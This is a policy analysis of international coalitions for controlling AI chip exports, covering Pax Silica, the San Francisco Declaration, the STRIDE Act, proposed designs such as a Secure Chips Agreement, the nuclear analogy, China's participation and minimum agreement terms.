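The United States can push allies into matching its chip controls, but they may drop those controls once the pressure ends. In a lasting coalition, governments would keep to common rules even when their own companies lost sales. No agreement on AI chips has achieved this yet. The largest existing group, Pax Silica, is based on political promises, and researchers' designs for more demanding coalitions are still only proposals.

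### What exists today

The US State Department launched Pax Silica in December 2025 to protect the supply chains behind AI, from minerals and energy to chips and data centres. The United States, the United Kingdom, Japan, South Korea, Singapore, Australia and Israel were the first to sign. *Tracking Pax Silica's Evolution* (2026), a timeline by the Washington think tank ITIF, counts 25 signatories by August 2026. Bean's *The Purpose and Promise of Pax Silica* counts 24 countries plus the European Union and Taiwan, and reports criticism that the group leaves out Canada and Mexico.

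The *Pax Silica Declaration* commits its members to little. They encourage joint projects, recognise the importance of cooperating on enforcement of their own technology rules and, for AI technology, "endeavor to provide access to trusted partners". The declaration lists no controlled goods, sets no rules on licences or cloud rentals, and contains no penalties. The European Commission, which signed for the EU in June 2026, has confirmed that it is not legally binding, according to a Euronews report cited in Tao's *EU joining Pax Silica comes at cost of AI independence* (2026). *Pax Silica*, an analysis by the Spanish think tank Elcano Royal Institute, finds no new semiconductor policy in the declaration and describes it mainly as a signal to the rest of the world.

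Ten members went a little further on 15 November 2026, when they signed the San Francisco Declaration. Times of Oman's *US, India and 8 other nations sign San Francisco Declaration* (2026) reports that they agreed to protect sensitive technologies, including materials and know-how, and critical infrastructure such as ports and power networks. They also proposed five working groups. Free Press Journal's *India Joins US-Led Pax Silica Initiative, Signs San Francisco Declaration*, citing the Financial Times, reports that the members want to draw up a joint list of critical technologies, which could become the first part of a real control regime. For now, the signatories have neither a common control list nor binding limits on exports to China, according to the Chinese news report *美国联合9国签署AI供应链安全宣言，欧盟准备跟进* (观察者网, 2026).

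The ten were the United States, Australia, India, Israel, Japan, South Korea, Qatar, Singapore, the UAE and the United Kingdom. The Netherlands, home to ASML, and Taiwan, home to TSMC, were not among them. Free Press Journal reported that the Netherlands, Germany, Sweden and the European Commission were expected to sign soon afterwards. Without Dutch and Taiwanese consent, the group could control EUV machines and most advanced processor dies only through American claims of authority over foreign goods.

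Membership does not guarantee a supply of chips either. Singapore helped found Pax Silica and signed the November declaration. Four days later, the new US licence requirement for advanced chips sent to Singapore took effect (Bureaucracy Times, *Washington Tightens AI Chip Controls in Five Countries, but Enforcement Questions Remain*, 2026). The UAE obtained licence-free imports through its own deal with Washington.

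Pax Silica's funding is also uncertain. In March 2026 the State Department said it intended to put $250 million into a Pax Silica fund, but *Ten Nations Agree to Secure AI Supply Chains* (Bureaucracy Times, 2026) could not determine from public records how much Congress had appropriated or the department had spent. The department also proposed up to $50 million for a system in Panama that would verify shipping records cryptographically and speed trusted cargo through customs. Bean thinks such a system could help enforce chip controls but finds few tangible results from Pax Silica so far. One project, a planned industrial hub in the Philippines about the size of 3,000 football fields, has drawn protests by tens of thousands of people, according to *US, Allies Sign AI Pact In SF* (Maxwell, 2026).

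The only rules that bind companies today are national export laws. A government in Pax Silica could approve every chip sale to China without breaking any legal duty to the other members.

The STRIDE Act, a bill in the US Congress, would impose one new duty, and only on the United States. Under the text published by Congress, the Secretary of State "shall coordinate" with countries that have significant chip industries and "shall seek" to align export controls with them. Just Security notes that the bill also covers design software, skilled staff and chemicals such as photoresist, and suggests combining this coordination with incentives and treaty-level commitments. Those additions would matter a great deal, because the Secretary could fulfil the duty by negotiating in good faith without reaching any agreement. The bill is not one of the three chip measures in the defence bill, and it will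 lapse in early January 2027 unless Congress passes it by then.

### Four designs

| Design | Members | Who decides | What it controls | How it checks | What members receive |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| New export-control group | The few states with choke points | A large majority, perhaps with a producer's veto | Chips, memory and chipmaking equipment | Shared licence and customs records | Assurance that competitors will not take the lost sales |
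| Belfield's Secure Chips Agreement | Chip producers first, then any state that regulates frontier AI | Members, relying on an international agency's findings | Exports of the most advanced chips | Chip register, audits and inspections | Access to those chips |
| Compute security, from Hendrycks and colleagues | Potentially all major powers | Each state for itself | Chips that could reach terrorists or hostile small states | Chip tracking and shared warnings | Protection from common enemies |
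| Global "pause button", from Al Ramiah and colleagues | In effect, every state able to train frontier AI | All the major AI powers would have to agree | Large training runs, and the chips they need | Limits built into chips, and tracking of chips and users | Assurance that rivals obey the same limits |

A new export-control group would be the smallest change. Its main advantage over the Wassenaar Arrangement would be a decision rule that doesn't let a single member keep an item off the common list.

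If each member has a 90% chance of supporting a new control, independently of the others, all 42 Wassenaar members would agree about 1% of the time (0.9⁴²). In a group of six, all members would agree 53% of the time, and at least five would agree 89% of the time. Most of the increase comes from having fewer members, and the rest comes from allowing one member to dissent.

Even if five members outvoted the Netherlands on lithography, the Dutch government would still have to write the rule and enforce it against ASML. A better arrangement might require the consent of the country whose companies make the item, and compensate that country for agreeing. The Dutch would then have a veto over lithography machines but not over Korean memory. Members would also have to start their controls on the same day because no country wants to be the first to give up the Chinese market, as CNAS (2026) points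 out.

Belfield would instead use the same control over chips to enforce standards for frontier AI. An International AI Agency would set the standards and inspect how well states applied them. Members of the Secure Chips Agreement would not export large quantities of the most advanced chips to states that fell short until they met the standards. This follows the example of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), whose members may export nuclear material to non-nuclear states only under international safeguards.

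The scheme could begin with a chip register based on reports from Nvidia, TSMC, Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta. If a chip went missing, its last recorded holder would be responsible, which would give every company in the supply chain a reason to check its customers. Belfield argues that access to new chips would remain a valuable reward because chips become outdated quickly. A country that already had 100,000 chips would still need the next generation to compete.

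Belfield would withhold chips from countries that regulate AI too little, whereas Washington has been encouraging its partners to regulate less. In June 2026, nearly three dozen countries signed a separate declaration under Pax Silica that favours pro-growth policies over strict AI regulation, according to MLex's *US publishes list of nations signing Pax Silica AI declaration* (2026). The two approaches could still share a chip register, but they would need different criteria for deciding who gets chips.

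Hendrycks and colleagues propose a less formal kind of cooperation. States would track high-end chips, warn allies about suspicious shipments and verify that owners had scrapped old chips. They could do this without agreeing on how to regulate AI companies. These measures would do little to limit AI training by a major power. Hendrycks and colleagues expect governments to restrain that training by threatening sabotage.

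Al Ramiah and colleagues (2025) propose a system that could stop dangerous training anywhere. It would combine tamper-proof limits on how many operations chips can perform, tracking of chips and users, and legal measures such as licences and caps on chip production. This is the only one of the four designs built to enforce a worldwide pause, and the hardest to achieve. The secure hardware it needs is years away, and a state outside the system could keep training on chips without these limits.

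### How far does the nuclear comparison hold?

Advanced AI chips, like nuclear material, come from few producers. They are easier to count than some nuclear material because each chip can have a serial number, while inspectors have to measure uranium and plutonium in powders and liquids. Belfield also cites a 2024 estimate that the most advanced AI chips make up fewer than one in 400,000 chips, so a regime could exempt ordinary electronics.

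Quantities of chips are harder to manage than quantities of nuclear material. Nuclear inspectors treat 25 kilograms of uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium as roughly enough for a bomb, a figure unchanged for decades. For AI, a comparable quantity might be the 32,000 H100s that could perform 10²⁶ operations in 90 days. If ChinaTalk's estimate for China is right, the world has about 20 million H100 equivalents. A register that accounted for 99.8% of them would miss 40,000, enough for one such run. At the low end of Barnett's range for efficiency gains, about 3,600 chips would be enough two years later. Inspectors would therefore have to become more accurate every year to offer the same assurance.

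Chips, unlike uranium, also have no clear line between civilian and dangerous uses. Most power reactors run on uranium that is not enriched enough for a bomb, and enriching it further takes special equipment. But a company can use the same GPUs to answer customers' questions and to train a dangerous model.

An even more important difference is that chips, unlike enrichment equipment, can be used over the internet. Nuclear inspectors who account for all the material have learned most of what they need to know. But even if every GPU is where it should be, a customer on another continent could be using them all for a forbidden training run, so a chip regime needs to check users as well as hardware.

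Rapid improvement in chips helps a coalition in one way. It makes a stock of GPUs lose its value within several years, which strengthens the threat to withhold future supplies. Enriched uranium keeps almost indefinitely, so a country that has stockpiled enough no longer needs its supplier.

The nuclear precedent is a useful guide to registers, inspections and conditions on exports, but a poor one to how long a particular limit will work.

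### Can a coalition against China become a regime that includes it?

A worldwide limit on AI development would have to include China. ChinaTalk estimates that China has access to about 2.5 million H100 equivalents, enough for more than 75 simultaneous training runs of 10²⁶ operations each. Export controls can slow the growth of that total but cannot stop China from using the chips it already has.

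China would have little reason to accept inspections from a group whose purpose was to keep it behind. 观察者网 reports that the Chinese foreign ministry responded to the San Francisco Declaration by calling AI the common wealth of humanity and rejecting closed, exclusive circles. *San Francisco Declaration Can't Stop the Trend of AI Cooperation* (2026), an article in the Chinese state newspaper Science and Technology Daily, accuses the signatories of politicising and blockading the supply chain. Such statements serve Beijing's interests, but they also suggest that it would be unwilling to accept Pax Silica's rules if invited to join later.

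Belfield expects an International AI Agency to begin with US allies, because of hostility between the US and China, Chinese anger about chip controls and Western fears of espionage. Under the chip agreement, China could then regain access to chips by meeting the same standard as everyone else. This is better for China than a permanent ban, but the offer only works if China wants the chips. Beijing's lack of interest in the H200 suggests that it may prefer to wait for domestic ones. As Huawei's output grows, the offer is likely to be worth less to China each year.

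A lasting coalition also depends on China believing the American offer. American policy on chip exports has changed direction several times since January 2025, so a Chinese government that opened its data centres to inspectors could reasonably doubt that the next administration would honour the deal. A published schedule that matched each step in inspection to specific export licences would help, but only if Congress wrote it into law.

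Hendrycks and colleagues avoid the problem by relying on deterrence. They argue that a state close to AI dominance should expect its rivals to sabotage the project, by cyberattack or even by striking its data centres. They call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. It requires no treaty between the United States and China, and the two countries could still cooperate against terrorists. But Hendrycks and colleagues say that defining thresholds for escalation is among the hardest problems, and a government that mistook an ordinary training run for a bid for dominance could start a war. Fear of sabotage would also encourage governments to hide or scatter their data centres, which would undermine the openness that the authors want.

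Some governments have started with safety rules and left chips out. On 9 November 2026, nine governments and nine companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic, signed the *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (Government.nl, 2026). They agreed to work on common evaluations and incident reporting. Developers also promised to have ways of restricting, pausing or shutting down their models, even during training. Neither the United States nor China signed, and the declaration contains no chip controls to hold companies to their promises. Only Japan and the United Kingdom signed both this declaration and the San Francisco declaration six days later, so the governments discussing how to slow a dangerous model are mostly not the ones discussing who controls the hardware.

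A coalition could keep its export-control group separate from a safety agreement, so that China could join the agreement without endorsing the controls. The safety rules would have to apply equally to American, European and Chinese companies, and inspectors would have to come from both inside and outside the coalition. The coalition could still restrict sales for military reasons, but it could not claim those restrictions were a safety measure, and it would have less leverage to get China to sign.

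### Dependence inside the coalition

The US order of 12 June 2026 led Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models, and allied customers could not use them until 1 July. The United Kingdom, Japan, South Korea and Australia had belonged to Pax Silica for six months, but they lost access despite its promise. The EU joined while the models were still unavailable (European Commission, *Commission signs Pax Silica declaration*, 2026). The Commission presented the decision as a contribution to Europe's technological sovereignty.

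By contrast, France described Pax Silica as an attempt to "colonize Europe", according to a Euronews report cited by Tao. The phrase is exaggerated, but the June order showed that the worry behind it is reasonable. Allies that help the United States keep chips and models away from others also strengthen a system that Washington can use against those same allies.

Two changes would have reduced the damage in June. The United States could have exempted customers in allied countries, or at least given them several weeks' notice. And if Anthropic had already verified where its customers were based and who owned them, it could have cut off only some of them. Customer checks would have protected allies in this case, though allies tend to see them as a burden imposed for America's benefit.

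Giving any group this much power is also dangerous. Hendrycks and colleagues warn that a state with a monopoly on the most powerful AI could reshape the world on its own terms and make a totalitarian government almost impossible to remove. A coalition that controlled most of the world's computing power would make it easier for its strongest member to obtain such a monopoly. Belfield describes chips that would begin a frontier training run only after several parties had approved it cryptographically, which would give each of them a veto. This would protect members from one another, but it would not protect countries outside the coalition. Belfield accepts that critics may see this as repeating the NPT's unfair division between states that are trusted with a dangerous technology and states that are not.

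### The least a workable agreement would need

The smallest useful group would probably be the United States, the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea, Taiwan and Germany. None of the other five recognises Taiwan as a state, and a US treaty needs the support of two-thirds of the Senate. Six matching national laws, with a published text explaining how they fit together, would therefore be more realistic than a treaty. The laws would need to cover six subjects.

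The common list should be short: advanced AI chips, HBM, EUV and immersion lithography machines, and the parts and servicing that keep those machines running. Members would review it twice a year and remove anything that China could already make in quantity.

The licensing rule should stop members from undercutting one another. If one member refused a sale, the others would consult it before approving a similar one. The Australia Group, which coordinates controls on chemical and biological goods, has a rule like this. The coalition's rule would have to apply to American chips as well as Dutch machines, so Washington could not approve H200 sales alone while asking ASML to give up its Chinese customers.

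Members would apply a common standard for checking large cloud computing customers on their own territory, including in data centres in the United States. In return, each government would promise not to cut off another member's users without notice, except in a narrowly defined emergency.

Members would exchange data on refused licences, the serial numbers of chips crossing their borders and the total computing power each large customer rents. A small joint office could match the records without seeing what customers were doing. It would need staff from several countries, so that no government could search the data alone.

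Cost sharing need not be expensive. Suppose a new control cost ASML €600 million a year in profit and a common fund covered half of it for three years. If the six members paid in proportion to the size of their economies, the United States would pay about 70%, or €210 million a year. That is little compared with the $31.2 billion it has awarded to chip factories. To avoid disputes over how much a company had lost, the fund could pay a fixed amount for each type of machine.

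Exit terms matter because a member could collect chips and secrets and then leave. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty lets a state withdraw with three months' notice. North Korea announced its withdrawal in 2003 and tested a nuclear weapon in 2006. A chip agreement could require two years' notice and continued inspections of any chips a country had imported as a member. The same terms should bind the United States, whose sudden policy changes have been as much of a problem for its allies as their reluctance has been for Washington.
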